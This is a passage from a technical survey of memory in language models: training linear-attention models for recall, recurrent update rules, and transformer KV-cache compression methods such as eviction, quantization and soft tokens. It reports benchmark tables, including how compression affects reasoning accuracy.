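| Kimi Delta Attention, ordinary training | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| With repeated sentences | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| With reweighted loss | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| With both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| With both, from the start of training | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax attention, ordinary training | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
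| Softmax attention, with both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

Averaged over the four linear models, the two remedies together added 18.5 percentage points on extraction and 5.2 on question answering, and raised perplexity by 2.0. Copy training raised perplexity far more, so these results suggest that recall and ordinary prediction can largely share the state.

In a smaller model with 62 million parameters, repeating sentences throughout training added 21.4 points on prompts that reproduce the words before the answer, compared with 8.0 points when sentences were repeated only in the last tenth of training. Both versions raised the loss by 0.029 nats. In the larger model, raising the target share of copies from 10% to 58% reduced extraction slightly and made the increase in loss more than five times as large. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

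The trade-off also shows why ordinary training does not produce this recall. For Kimi Delta Attention, the combined remedies raised the average loss by 0.054 nats, whereas its deficit on rare-pair completions had added only about 0.002 nats to that loss.

### Softmax attention improves too

On completions whose pair was at least 512 tokens back, the remedies shrank the linear models' deficit relative to softmax attention trained the same way by only 29% to 40%, depending on the model. All four linear models had a lower loss on these tokens than the softmax model with ordinary training, but that comparison favors them because the same training also lowered the softmax model's loss by 0.37 nats.

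Better training therefore removes some of the difference between the architectures, but most of it remains. The rest isn't necessarily due to capacity, because the same data can teach a skill to one architecture and not to another. Softmax attention learned to copy from ordinary text, but DeltaNet did not. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that linear attention favours recent text and attends less selectively, which would make distant lookups harder to learn.

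Even a model with a complete cache may not learn to retrieve from it. *State Space Attention* (2026) compares 24 ways of training small transformers to retrieve. The best one succeeded in 6 of 12 cases, although every model had access to its full context. Longer training on language beforehand improved the results.

### Right tokens, wrong answers

In needle tests, the remedies raised token accuracy more consistently than the number of fully correct answers, partly because errors add up over a long answer, as with the 64-digit passkey. At 98% accuracy per token, a 20-token identifier is fully correct 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). At 96%, it is fully correct only 44% of the time.

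Actual results can be worse than this. After training with both remedies from the start, Kimi Delta Attention predicted 96% of the tokens of a UUID hidden in 4,096 tokens of text, but wrote only 18% of the UUIDs correctly. The gap is probably due to teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. Those tokens are an exact cue for the next, so the hard part is finding the beginning. If a model predicted the first token of a 20-token identifier correctly only 18% of the time but always got the other 19 right, its token accuracy would be (0.18 + 19)/20, or 96%.

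When the prompt ended with the exact words that preceded the UUID in the text, the same model wrote 57% of the UUIDs in full. For needles whose value was a pair of words, its score rose from 24% to 98%. The memory evidently held nearly all the word pairs, but the other prompt failed to retrieve most of them.

Some failures followed no obvious pattern. With the standard prompt, this model found a number hidden in an essay 99% of the time at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. If a full memory had caused the drop at 4,000 tokens, accuracy would not have recovered at 8,000. For Gated DeltaNet, the remedies lowered accuracy at finding the same kind of hidden number from 72% to 4% at 4,000 tokens with one prompt and raised it from 62% to 88% with another.

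Every recurrent model failed the hardest multi-key tests, where the text consists entirely of needles, with or without the remedies. Softmax attention scored up to 62% when both keys and values were UUIDs. A text of 4,000 tokens has room for only a few dozen such pairs, which would take fewer than 20,000 bits even if the model stored every key in full. At about 0.4 bits per number, the rate measured in layers trained for recall, one layer of these models could hold about 52,000 bits. The models therefore seem to have failed because they lacked a skill that the remedies did not teach, not because their memory was too small.

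### Earlier remedies

Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to improve recall without enlarging the state. In *Just read twice*, they changed only the prompt, repeating the document and question. By the second reading, the model has already seen the question, so what it keeps from the document can depend on what is being asked. They proved that a recurrent model can find the items common to two lists with memory proportional to the shorter list if it reads both lists twice, but may need memory proportional to the longer list if it reads them only once.

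Reading the text twice added 11.0 points on average across 16 recurrent models and six tasks, but transformers improved too. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, Mamba rose from 34.7% to 46.5% and a transformer from 47.8% to 57.8%. The transformer still had access to the whole text after one reading, so most of Mamba's gain may have little to do with memory. The method also requires the original text for the second reading.

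Soon after, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued in *Birdie* that next-token prediction seldom requires retrieval, partly because developers remove repeated passages from training data. They combined next-token prediction with tasks such as copying a text, restoring shuffled or masked text, and reproducing the words between two given markers. A small separate model adjusted the mixture during training.

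Recurrent models with 1.4 billion parameters were tested on looking up numbers in phone books of 750 to 800 entries. Models trained only to predict the next token did poorly even when asked for one number. Models trained with the new objectives found a single number every time, but their accuracy fell as they were asked for more numbers, up to 32. The new objectives hardly changed average scores on 21 general benchmarks.

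The objectives produced only part of the improvement. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the share of responses containing the right answer rose from 16.6% to 27.2% with the objectives alone, and to 55.8% when the model also read the passage backwards. A transformer trained in the ordinary way reached 63.6%. Blouir and colleagues tried adding the objectives in a second stage after ordinary training and failed, but Lindqvist and Orvieto's remedies worked when applied in the last fifth of a single training run.

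Training for explicit recall can help transformers as well. *RecaLLM* (2026) rewards models for copying relevant passages from the context while they reason, and restricts what they can write while copying. Removing the restriction lowered the average score from 71.3 to 69.4. Scores fell much more on tasks that need exact wording, but rose on tasks where exact wording mattered less.

### Better update rules

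The update rule determines what a state of a given size retains, so changing it is a third option besides better training and a larger state. The rule in Gated DeltaNet-2 is

Sₜ = (I − kₜ(bₜ⊙kₜ)ᵀ)DₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜ(wₜ⊙vₜ)ᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and I is the matrix that leaves a state unchanged. Dₜ applies the same kind of forgetting as Kimi Delta Attention. The list bₜ controls which coordinates of the key the layer uses to find and erase old content, and wₜ controls which entries of the new value it writes.

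Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared this rule with others at equal state size in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Layer | UUID needle, 2K tokens | UUID needle, 4K tokens | Multi-key needle, 1K tokens | Multi-key needle, 4K tokens | Six document tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 38.6% | 14.4% | 29.0% | 21.4% | 26.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 54.2% | 60.6% | 58.0% | 27.8% | 28.1% |
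| Kimi Delta Attention | 63.2% | 26.2% | 54.0% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 89.8% | 31.8% | 72.6% | 37.8% | 29.9% |

Gated DeltaNet-2 leads in every column except the UUID needle at 4,000 tokens, where the older Gated DeltaNet retrieves almost twice as many UUIDs. Much of the gain comes from the delta rule. A control without it, but with the same state size, parameter count and number of gates, retrieved 72.1% of the UUIDs at 2,000 tokens, compared with 89.8% for Gated DeltaNet-2. The control's perplexity on Wikipedia text was only slightly higher, at 16.3 compared with 15.9.

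The differences are much smaller on real documents. A transformer scored 38.1% on the same six tasks. On the two extraction tasks, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored about 3 points higher than Kimi Delta Attention. Lindqvist and Orvieto raised Kimi Delta Attention's extraction score by 28 points through training alone. The models differ in size and training data, but these results suggest that better training can improve extraction more than a better update rule can.

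Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained models with 31.6 billion parameters that combine recurrent layers with a few full-attention layers. The Gated DeltaNet-2 model averaged 62.7% on general benchmarks, compared with 61.3% for the Kimi Delta Attention model. These benchmarks do not measure recall separately from other abilities, and the full-attention layers could do any recall they require.

*Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) changes the rule again so that a layer can erase under one key and write under another. For example, if Anna's extension passes to a new colleague, the layer could remove the number under Anna's name and store it under the colleague's.

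### Whether a run learns to recall at all

Training for recall can be unreliable. Boesch and Wee repeated their experiment with four pairs among distractors, changing only the random seed between runs. The model learned the task in 1 run in 10 when the distance between pairs and queries was always at its maximum, and in 7 runs in 10 when the distance varied during training.

On texts four times as long, training with randomly varied distances failed in all nine runs, but increasing the distance gradually worked in four out of five. At double that length, the gradual schedule failed in all six runs, but all six succeeded when the distance increased only while the model was still answering well. Testing only the first schedule would have wrongly suggested that the architecture could not do the task.

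Boesch and Wee report similar results for larger recurrent models that they converted from transformers. With the schedule tied to accuracy, all three runs at 1.7 billion parameters learned the task. At 8 billion, two of three did, and average recall rose from zero to 90%. But the models performed at chance on tokens that had not served as keys and values in training. They had learned to look up particular symbols, but a useful memory must handle any name or number.

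### When the state is full

A decline in recall as a text contains more facts does not prove that the state is full, because a poorly trained model may use only a small part of it. The S/32 rule is the clearest evidence of a capacity limit because it comes from layers trained directly on random pairs.

The same measurements give a rough limit for ordinary text. The estimated 40,000 seven-digit codes that the 20 layers of Lindqvist and Orvieto's models can hold amount to about a million bits. Storing each token separately takes 15 bits, which leaves room for 70,000 tokens. With ideal compression, each token would take 3.5 bits, based on the models' loss on web text, and the limit would be about 300,000 tokens. Both limits are well above 32,768 tokens, so DeltaNet probably reached only 77% accuracy on passages of that length because it had not been trained at that length.

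When a model has to recall a few dozen facts from a few thousand tokens, the obstacle is more likely to be training than memory size, and a larger state may go unused. If any detail in a million-token archive might be needed later, the memory is probably too small. Even with ideal compression, the archive would take about 3.5 million bits, more than three times what these models could hold, unless their layers learned to store far more bits per number than any that Lindqvist and Orvieto tested.

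## What is lost when a transformer's cache or prompt is compressed?

A transformer with full attention starts with a complete record of the text, so the effect of shrinking its cache or prompt is easy to isolate. If a model answers correctly with the full cache and wrongly with a smaller one, the compression caused the error.

A transformer reads the whole prompt and fills the cache during prefill, then writes its answer token by token during decoding. The information a compression method loses depends largely on when it acts and whether the model has read the question by then.

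### What each method discards

The best-known eviction methods date from 2023 and 2024, and newer work mostly uses them as baselines. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens of a text and a window of the most recent ones, and deletes everything in between. Transformers give the first tokens, called attention sinks, a large share of attention whatever they contain. At every decoding step, H2O deletes the tokens that have received the least total attention so far, except for recent ones. *SelKV* (2026) points out that rescoring tokens at every step slows decoding considerably. SnapKV selects tokens only once, at the end of prefill. In each head, it scores earlier tokens by the attention they receive from the last few tokens of the prompt. It then averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so it tends to keep short runs of text.

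Merging combines an entry with a similar one, often by averaging them. Both tokens leave a trace, but Khalaf and colleagues note that softmax can no longer give them different weights. Quantization keeps every entry but stores its numbers less precisely. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests, a cache at 3.5 bits per number performed almost as well as the original at 16 bits. Accuracy falls as precision approaches one or two bits, so quantization alone compresses a cache less than fivefold.

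| Method | What it discards | When | Can the model recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The middle of the text | As the window moves | No |
| H2O | Tokens with little total attention | At every decoding step | No |
| SnapKV | Tokens that the end of the prompt attends to least | Once, after prefill | No |
| Merging | The differences between merged tokens | During or after prefill | No |
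| Quantization | The fine detail of every number | On storing an entry | No, but every token remains in rough form |
| Soft tokens | Whatever the learned vectors omit | Before the main model reads the text | Only if the system also keeps the text |
| Selection without deletion | Nothing | – | Yes, the full cache still exists |

Selection without deletion keeps every cache entry but reads only a few for each new query, as in Quest (2024). Other systems move the full cache to the computer's main memory and fetch the blocks each query needs. These methods save reading time or space on the graphics processor, but they don't shrink the cache as a whole, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that fetching adds work to every decoding step.

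### Ten words and room for three

Suppose Anna leaves her house-sitter a ten-word note: "Dear Sam, code 5820, feed cat twice daily, thanks, Anna." Each word is one cache entry, and the cache has room for only three. The attention weights below are invented but typical. The first column of numbers adds up to ten because the attention weights from each of the ten words add up to one.

| Word | Total attention during reading | Attention from the last word | Attention from "What is the code?" |
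|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 4.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sam | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| code | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 5820 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| feed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| cat | 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| twice | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| daily | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| thanks | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Anna | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

StreamingLLM keeps "Dear", "thanks" and "Anna". H2O keeps the latest word and the two with the highest total attention, "Dear" and "cat". If SnapKV uses only the last word's attention, it keeps that word, "Dear" and "Sam". All three lose the code. It drew little attention because nothing later in the note depended on it, but a low attention score doesn't show whether a later question will need the word.

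If the question comes before the deletion, SnapKV can rank the words by the last column. It then keeps "5820", "code" and "Dear", and the model answers correctly. But if Sam next asks how often the cat eats, the model can't look up the answer because "twice" and "daily" have been deleted. A method that selects words without deleting any can handle both questions by reading a different three words each time, but it has to store all ten.

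Quantization would fit the same memory budget by storing all ten words at 4.8 bits per number instead of 16. Merging might combine "code", "5820" and "feed" into one entry. If their value vectors point in unrelated directions, "5820" makes up only a third of what the model reads back.

### When the compressor sees the question

*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) tested plain SnapKV and a version labelled SnapKV-QA on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. SnapKV-QA is evidently the one given the question. Both kept one sixteenth of the cache. The needle tests used texts of 16,000 tokens.

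| Test | Full cache | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on medical records | 76.8 | 10.5 | 76.3 |
| Number needle | 100.0 | 4.2 | 99.4 |
| UUID needle | 99.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Haystack of UUID needles | 99.8 | 0.2 | 27.0 |
| Summaries of government reports | 30.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

When the question is visible during compression, scores on the medical questions and the number needle recover almost completely. Without it, the medical score of 10.5 is lower than guessing among the five options would give, so compression must have damaged more than the model's memory of the records.

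The UUID needle is still lost even when the question is visible. This is likely because the question attends to the needle's name and perhaps the start of its value, while the model looks up the later characters only as it writes them. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In a needle test with the question visible and room for only 32 entries, SnapKV recovered 74.7% of the answer's words and H2O 42.1%, compared with 98.9% for the full cache. SnapKV recovered all of the words when it made the same kind of selection one decoding step later. The model's queries seem to indicate more precisely which entries are relevant once it starts to answer.

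A compressor can also be given the type of question but not the question itself. *TaskPress* (2026) gives the compressor short instructions for the various needle tests. With three quarters of the cache deleted, it was more accurate than the other methods in the comparison, but relatively weak on two of the multi-key tests. Every line in those tests is a needle, so an instruction to look for needles helps little. The paper attributes the weakness to attention spread over too many possible targets.

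A compression method designed for unknown questions can still handle them poorly. Expected Attention scores cache entries by how much attention it predicts future queries will give them. In *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (2026), it did worse than keeping the start of the text and the most recent tokens at the same budget.

### Asking the model to repeat the text

Another approach selects which cache entries to keep before any question is asked. In KVzip (2025), the model reads its prompt a second time, as if it had to reproduce it, and the method keeps the entries that receive strong attention during this repetition. A door code draws attention because the model needs it to repeat the sentence that contains it. The extra pass takes a lot of computation.

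*KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) reduces this computation by repeating only selected tokens. A quick test called KeyDiff finds the tokens whose keys differ most from the others. The model processes these tokens again with access to the full cache, and each cache entry's score is the strongest attention it receives from any of them. The method then deletes the lowest-scoring entries. It uses the task instruction but not the question.

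The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on RULER texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Cache kept | Method | UUID needle | Several keys in an essay | Haystack of number needles | Haystack of UUID needles | Average, 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 93.4 |
| 10% | KVzip | 100.0 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 82.4 |
| 10% | KV² | 100.0 | 99.0 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 75.7 |
| 5% | KVzip | 86.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 6.6 | 58.8 |
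| 5% | KV² | 100.0 | 97.8 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 70.1 |
| 2% | KVzip | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| 2% | KV² | 93.8 | 93.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 64.4 |

Query-agnostic compression, which is done before the question is known, can preserve some exact details. With 2% of the cache, KV² still finds a lone UUID in an essay 93.8% of the time. But KV² starts from tokens that stand out, and a UUID does not stand out among hundreds of others. With 10% of the cache, KVzip, which has the model repeat the whole context, does much better than KV² on contexts full of UUIDs, but its lead disappears at very small cache sizes.

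The whole text takes at most about 280,000 bits to store, while 2% of its cache holds about 340 million, so a lack of space cannot explain these failures. The compressed cache stores thousands of numbers for each token it keeps and none for the others.

Longer inputs give the same result. On InfiniteBench, whose texts exceed 100,000 tokens, models with the full cache correctly answered 60% to 64% of queries about a long key-value list. With caches compressed to between 2% and 10% of full size, every run scored zero except one KVzip run, which scored 8%. KV² still found all the passkeys at each of these sizes. The test used only a tenth of the benchmark's questions, but a drop from 60% to zero is far too large to be a sampling error.

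### Keeping a rough copy of every token

AnchorKV, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, never deletes a token. It stores one token in 128 exactly, as an anchor. For each remaining token, it represents the key and value as scaled copies of the anchor vectors closest in direction, which takes only a few bytes. Even when the cosine between a vector and its anchor is 0.9, the copy's error is √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44% of the vector's length. The method uses the rest of its memory budget to store corrections, at 2 bits per number, for the tokens whose errors would change the model's output most.

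AnchorKV chooses its corrections using the same kind of attention scores as SnapKV, so it can also miss tokens that are needed to answer a later question. Those tokens stay in rough form, though, and a later query can still attend to them.

AnchorKV scored 0.94 on the 64-digit passkey, with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens and a cache one fifth of the original size. The full cache scored 0.99 and the best eviction method scored 0.18. The few weak results came from passkeys placed early in the longest texts.

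With the cache compressed to one twentieth of its original size, AnchorKV kept at least 60% of the full-cache score on every RULER task with Llama 3.1 8B. It did worst on the task that uses a haystack of UUIDs, where the best eviction method kept about 15%. KV² scored close to zero on that task at the same nominal budget, although the studies used different text lengths and settings. Across all tasks at 32,000 tokens, AnchorKV kept 93.5% of the full score with the 8B Llama model and 99.3% with the 70B model.

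A badly reconstructed key can attract attention that the exact key would not have received, a risk that deleting keys avoids. Rebuilding the vectors also takes time. At 32,000 tokens, decoding took 1.3 times as long as with the full cache, but from 96,000 tokens on it was slightly faster because the model had less memory to read.

### Training a model whose cache compresses well

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged. *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) shows that how far a cache can shrink depends on the model as well as the text. It proves that for almost any function of a text, one transformer can compute the function with a cache that compresses to a single entry, while another computes the same function with a cache that cannot lose even one entry without a large error.

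Their example is a model that computes the share of each letter in a text by averaging over all tokens. Suppose it has read six A's and three B's, and we replace the nine entries with one that holds their average, two thirds A. If another A follows, the correct share is 7/10, but the model now averages two entries instead of ten and gets (2/3 + 1)/2, or 5/6. A model could correct the error by also recording how many letters each entry stands for, but ordinary training doesn't reward this.

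Gelberg and colleagues therefore continued training two small Qwen2.5 models on about 5 billion tokens while hiding part of the cache. The models learned to make the same predictions with the partial cache as with the full one. The researchers then removed the parts that hid the cache, leaving ordinary transformers, and compressed the models' caches with existing methods. The table shows how often the models found a passkey after this compression.

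| Cache kept | 0.5B, original | 0.5B, retrained | 1.5B, original | 1.5B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 15% | 13% | 22% | 23% |
| 30% | 23% | 34% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 28% | 47% | 49% | 67% |

The training helps when at least about a quarter of the cache remains and has almost no effect below that. Prediction, however, improved even with 5% of the cache. On ordinary web text, the larger model's first choice for the next token with 5% of the cache matched its choice with the full cache for 89.2% of tokens before this training and 90.9% after it. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because in the prediction test the researchers fitted the compressed cache to the same passage they scored it on, which inflates the result.

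The larger gain was on long-document questions with 10% of the cache, where retraining raised accuracy from 22.2% to 30.3%. Each question has four options, so the original model did no better than chance (25%), and it is hard to say how much the retraining helped the model remember.

### From gist tokens to latent contexts

Soft tokens replace the text before the main model has to store it. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), an early version of this method, inserted a few special tokens after an instruction and blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction, so the instruction could affect the answer only through these gist tokens. The answers were often as good as with the full instruction, but the models reproduced exact wording less reliably. Asked to choose from a list of news categories, one model answered "Culture" when the list said "Arts & Culture".

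*A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024), a systematic study of gist tokens in long texts, identified three patterns of failure:

- **Lost by the boundary.** These models compress a text segment by segment. At the start of a segment they have almost no ordinary text to read and must rely on gist tokens, so both their predictions and their answers get worse.
- **Lost if surprise.** Details that fit the theme of the text survive better than unexpected ones. KeyDiff has the opposite bias, since it favours tokens that stand out.
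- **Lost along the way.** A long needle spreads over several gist tokens. The model may find its beginning and then lose track while copying the rest.

*UniGist* (2025) attributes the boundary problem to training. Most tokens in ordinary text attend only weakly to earlier segments, so training on one segment at a time does little to teach a model to use its compressed memory.

Li and colleagues trained soft tokens on a much larger scale, using nearly 400 billion tokens per model. An encoder with 0.6 billion parameters reads the text in windows of 1,024 tokens and produces one vector per token. It averages the vectors in each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and a small network converts the average into an input vector for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. During training, compressed and ordinary passages alternated, and the loss covered only the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues also had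 the model write out compressed texts in full, so that it would learn to preserve details.

| Tokens per vector | Number needle | UUID needle | Haystack of UUID needles | Report summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 30.9 | 24.0 |
| 8 | 98.2 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 30.7 | 23.5 |
| 16 | 90.0 | 59.4 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 23.5 |

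Summary scores barely change, while recall of UUIDs falls steeply between 4 and 16 tokens per vector. The short number is recalled more accurately than the long identifier, as the third gist-token failure would suggest. When the 16-token model read uncompressed text, its RULER average at 16,000 tokens was 89.1, compared with 93.5 for the original model, so retraining rather than compression accounts for 4.4 of the 26.5 points it lost.

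At a compression ratio of 4, KVzip scores slightly higher than the soft-token models on RULER (93.9 against 90.9), but at a ratio of 16 it scores lower (58.0 against 67.0). The soft-token models also use less memory during prefill, because the large model never reads the full text. With 512,000 tokens, the 16-token model needed 23 gigabytes, whereas all the cache-based methods failed on a processor with 141 gigabytes of memory.

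### Summaries and lookups at the same budget

LongBench tests both summarization and passage retrieval, so it allows a direct comparison. The table gives scores for summaries of government reports and for passage retrieval, with full-cache scores in brackets. Attention Matching, which Li and colleagues tested, replaces the cache with a smaller set of new keys and values that reproduce the original attention as closely as possible. The last two rows come from *COMPILERKV* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the methods kept 512 tokens of each text in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

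| Method | Cache kept | Question visible | Report summaries | Passage retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Matching | 1/16 | no | 31.6 (30.6) | 47.0 (95.0) |
| KVzip | 10% | no | 32.1 (35.1) | 61.0 (99.5) |
| KV² | 10% | no | 30.5 (35.1) | 99.0 (99.5) |
| KV² | 5% | no | 27.5 (35.1) | 98.0 (99.5) |
| KV² | 2% | no | 25.1 (35.1) | 76.5 (99.5) |
| SnapKV | 1/16 | yes | 21.6 (30.6) | 92.5 (95.0) |
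| SnapKV | 512 tokens | yes | 24.1 (32.9) | 87.0 (87.0) |
| CompilerKV | 512 tokens | yes | 32.2 (32.9) | 86.0 (87.0) |

Attention Matching and KVzip preserve summary quality but make retrieval worse. SnapKV does the reverse when it has access to the question. It can use a question about one passage to choose the few tokens to keep, but a request for a summary doesn't narrow the choice, and a good summary draws on the whole text. Whether compression preserves the gist or the details therefore depends on what information the compressor has when it deletes tokens.

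KV² also preserves performance on retrieval better than on summarization, even with the question hidden. This may be because the retrieval task asks for the number of the paragraph that matches a given description. A few distinctive words from each paragraph are enough for that, and KV² tends to keep such words. The task is therefore a weaker test of exact recall than a haystack of UUIDs. Summaries are scored by the words they share with a reference summary, so even a vague one earns some points. Over all 16 LongBench tasks, KV² averaged 33.6 with 2% of the cache and 39.9 with 5%, compared with 49.3 for the full cache.

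CompilerKV loses little on either task. Yang and colleagues used about 50,000 sample prompts to determine in advance which attention heads reliably indicate what matters and how cautiously to compress different kinds of prompt. CompilerKV has the same budget as SnapKV, so SnapKV's weak summaries must come largely from a poor choice of tokens, not a lack of room. On a needle test at 32,000 tokens, CompilerKV scored 0.89 and SnapKV 0.42.

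## Does reasoning survive compression?

Only problems whose premises lie in the compressed part of the context test whether reasoning survives compression. It is commonly believed that compressing a model's memory loses details but leaves its reasoning intact, but people mean different things by "reasoning". Some mean a low average loss. Others mean solving a problem whose premises lie in recent text, such as a three-sentence puzzle at the end of a long prompt. A model can do that with its sliding window alone, so success is not evidence about the compressed memory.

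Suppose page 2 of Anna's house notes gives the door code as 5820, and page 90 says the alarm code is the door code plus seven. Any model that reaches page 90 can do the addition, but it gets the alarm code right only if its memory of page 2 still returns 5820.

### Small differences in loss, large differences in accuracy

Average loss is a poor predictor even of problem-solving performance. In *AbridgeKV*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 2 billion tokens of worked mathematics. One version kept its full cache, while the others replaced each finished stretch of their reasoning with the cache entries of a few learned tokens. Every version then tried each of 446 competition problems eight times, writing up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.

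| Version | Cache entries kept per 512 tokens | Loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 512 | 0.416 | 43.8% |
| AbridgeKV | 128 | 0.422 | 43.0% |
| AbridgeKV with equal budgets in all layers | 128 | 0.423 | 41.5% |
| The same, with learned tokens positioned after the block they replace | 128 | 0.430 | 35.3% |
| LightThinker, an earlier method | 97 | 0.439 | 33.3% |

The fourth version's loss is 0.0135 nats per token higher than with the full cache, but its accuracy is 8.5 points lower. Solutions in this test averaged about 13,000 tokens, so the difference adds up to about 175 nats per solution, and a few wrong steps can invalidate a proof.

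### Deleting entries in the middle of a thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. As the chain grows, the model's earlier results end up far back in the context. A method that shrinks the cache while the model writes can delete premises that later steps depend on.

In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) limited five models to 128 to 512 cache entries on eight benchmarks. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder mathematics (MATH-500). R-KV, an eviction method designed for reasoning, also removes near-duplicate entries. The SnapKV variant repeats its selection every 128 tokens.

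| Method | GSM8K, 128 entries | GSM8K, 512 entries | MATH-500, 128 entries | MATH-500, 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 70% | 70% | 46% | 46% |
| SnapKV variant | 72% | 72% | 42% | 41% |
| H2O | 37% | 61% | 20% | 36% |
| StreamingLLM | 6% | 56% | 3% | 29% |
| R-KV | 5% | 17% | 3% | 2% |

The SnapKV row is weaker evidence that reasoning survives than it looks, because the test stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports that the same model, with a full cache and a higher limit, writes 4,410 tokens on average for MATH-500. The full-cache model must have been cut off on many problems, so its score was easier to match. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues justify the limit partly by the average output length, but they measured that length with the limit in place.

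Harder problems with longer outputs give a less favourable picture. *TriAttention* (2026) compares eviction methods at equal cache budgets on AIME, an American mathematics competition, with outputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Its own method estimates a token's importance from the distances at which each attention head usually looks back. These are the scores on the 2025 problems:

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | R-KV | TriAttention |
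|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.8% | 20.0% | 17.5% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama | 31.4% | 6.7% | 11.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 34.2% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 60.0% | 36.7% | 39.2% | 49.2% |

Every method loses accuracy on every model, and the ranking of SnapKV and R-KV changes between models. *Back from the Future* (2026) reports a similar loss for Qwen3-8B on 90 older AIME problems. With 4,096 cache entries and outputs of up to 16,384 tokens, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 36.7% under the best eviction method and to 14.4% under the worst.

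*Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 22% with 70% of the cache kept to zero with 50% kept, and concludes that no better way of scoring tokens could prevent this. That conclusion is too strong, because TriAttention scored 68.4% on MATH-500 with only 1,024 cache entries, against 69.6% for full attention.

A drop in accuracy after eviction may mean that the model lost a premise or an earlier result, but it may also mean that the deletion disrupted the attention mechanism. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) traces catastrophic failures to the deletion of a small fraction of tokens with abnormally large value vectors, which sends the model into repetitive loops. The paper's method protects these tokens and adds some randomness to the choice of deletions. It kept only a quarter of the cache and still had higher average accuracy than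 a leading method that keeps every entry but reads only some.

### Longer chains

Compression can also make the chain of reasoning longer. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, using R-KV to cut the cache to a quarter of its size lengthened the average output on MATH-500 by 38.8% for a distilled Qwen model and by 79.0% for a distilled Llama model. The increase was widespread, with outputs getting longer on up to 399 of the 500 problems. The Llama model reads a quarter of the cache for each token but generates 1.79 times as many tokens. It still reads less than half as much in total, but the saving is much smaller than the cut in cache size suggests.

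Accuracy can hide the harm that compression does to reasoning. On the 446 competition problems, R-KV with 4,096 entries scored 42.6%, only 1.2 points below the full cache. But it wrote 40% more tokens, and 32% of its attempts hit the length limit, compared with 3.4% for the full cache. Cai and colleagues explain that a model tends to recompute results that eviction has removed. *AvoKV-E* (2026) lists the same symptom, along with loops and reasoning chains that never reach an answer. A score measured with a generous length limit therefore partly reflects the model's ability to redo its work.

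### Right answers with broken derivations

A model may also reach the right answer without being able to justify it. Ai, He and Guo (*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, 2026) had Qwen3-8B write its chain of thought with a full cache. They then compressed the finished chain's cache to 256 tokens and had the model write out its answer. A language model judged whether the written solution supported the answer, and its verdicts matched a human checker's 94.6% of the time.

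The next table adds results for the same model without chain of thought, and for a cache stored at 2 bits per number with no deletions. GPQA-Diamond contains multiple-choice science questions, MedCalc contains clinical calculations, and the RULER task contains questions about 32,000 tokens of text.

| Task | No chain of thought | Full cache | 2 bits per number | SnapKV, 256 tokens | Correct answers with faulty reasoning: full cache | Correct answers with faulty reasoning: SnapKV |
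|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 18.9% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 50.0% | 4.3% | 65.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.3% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 42.3% | 76.9% |
| MedCalc | 31.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 6.2% | 13.3% |
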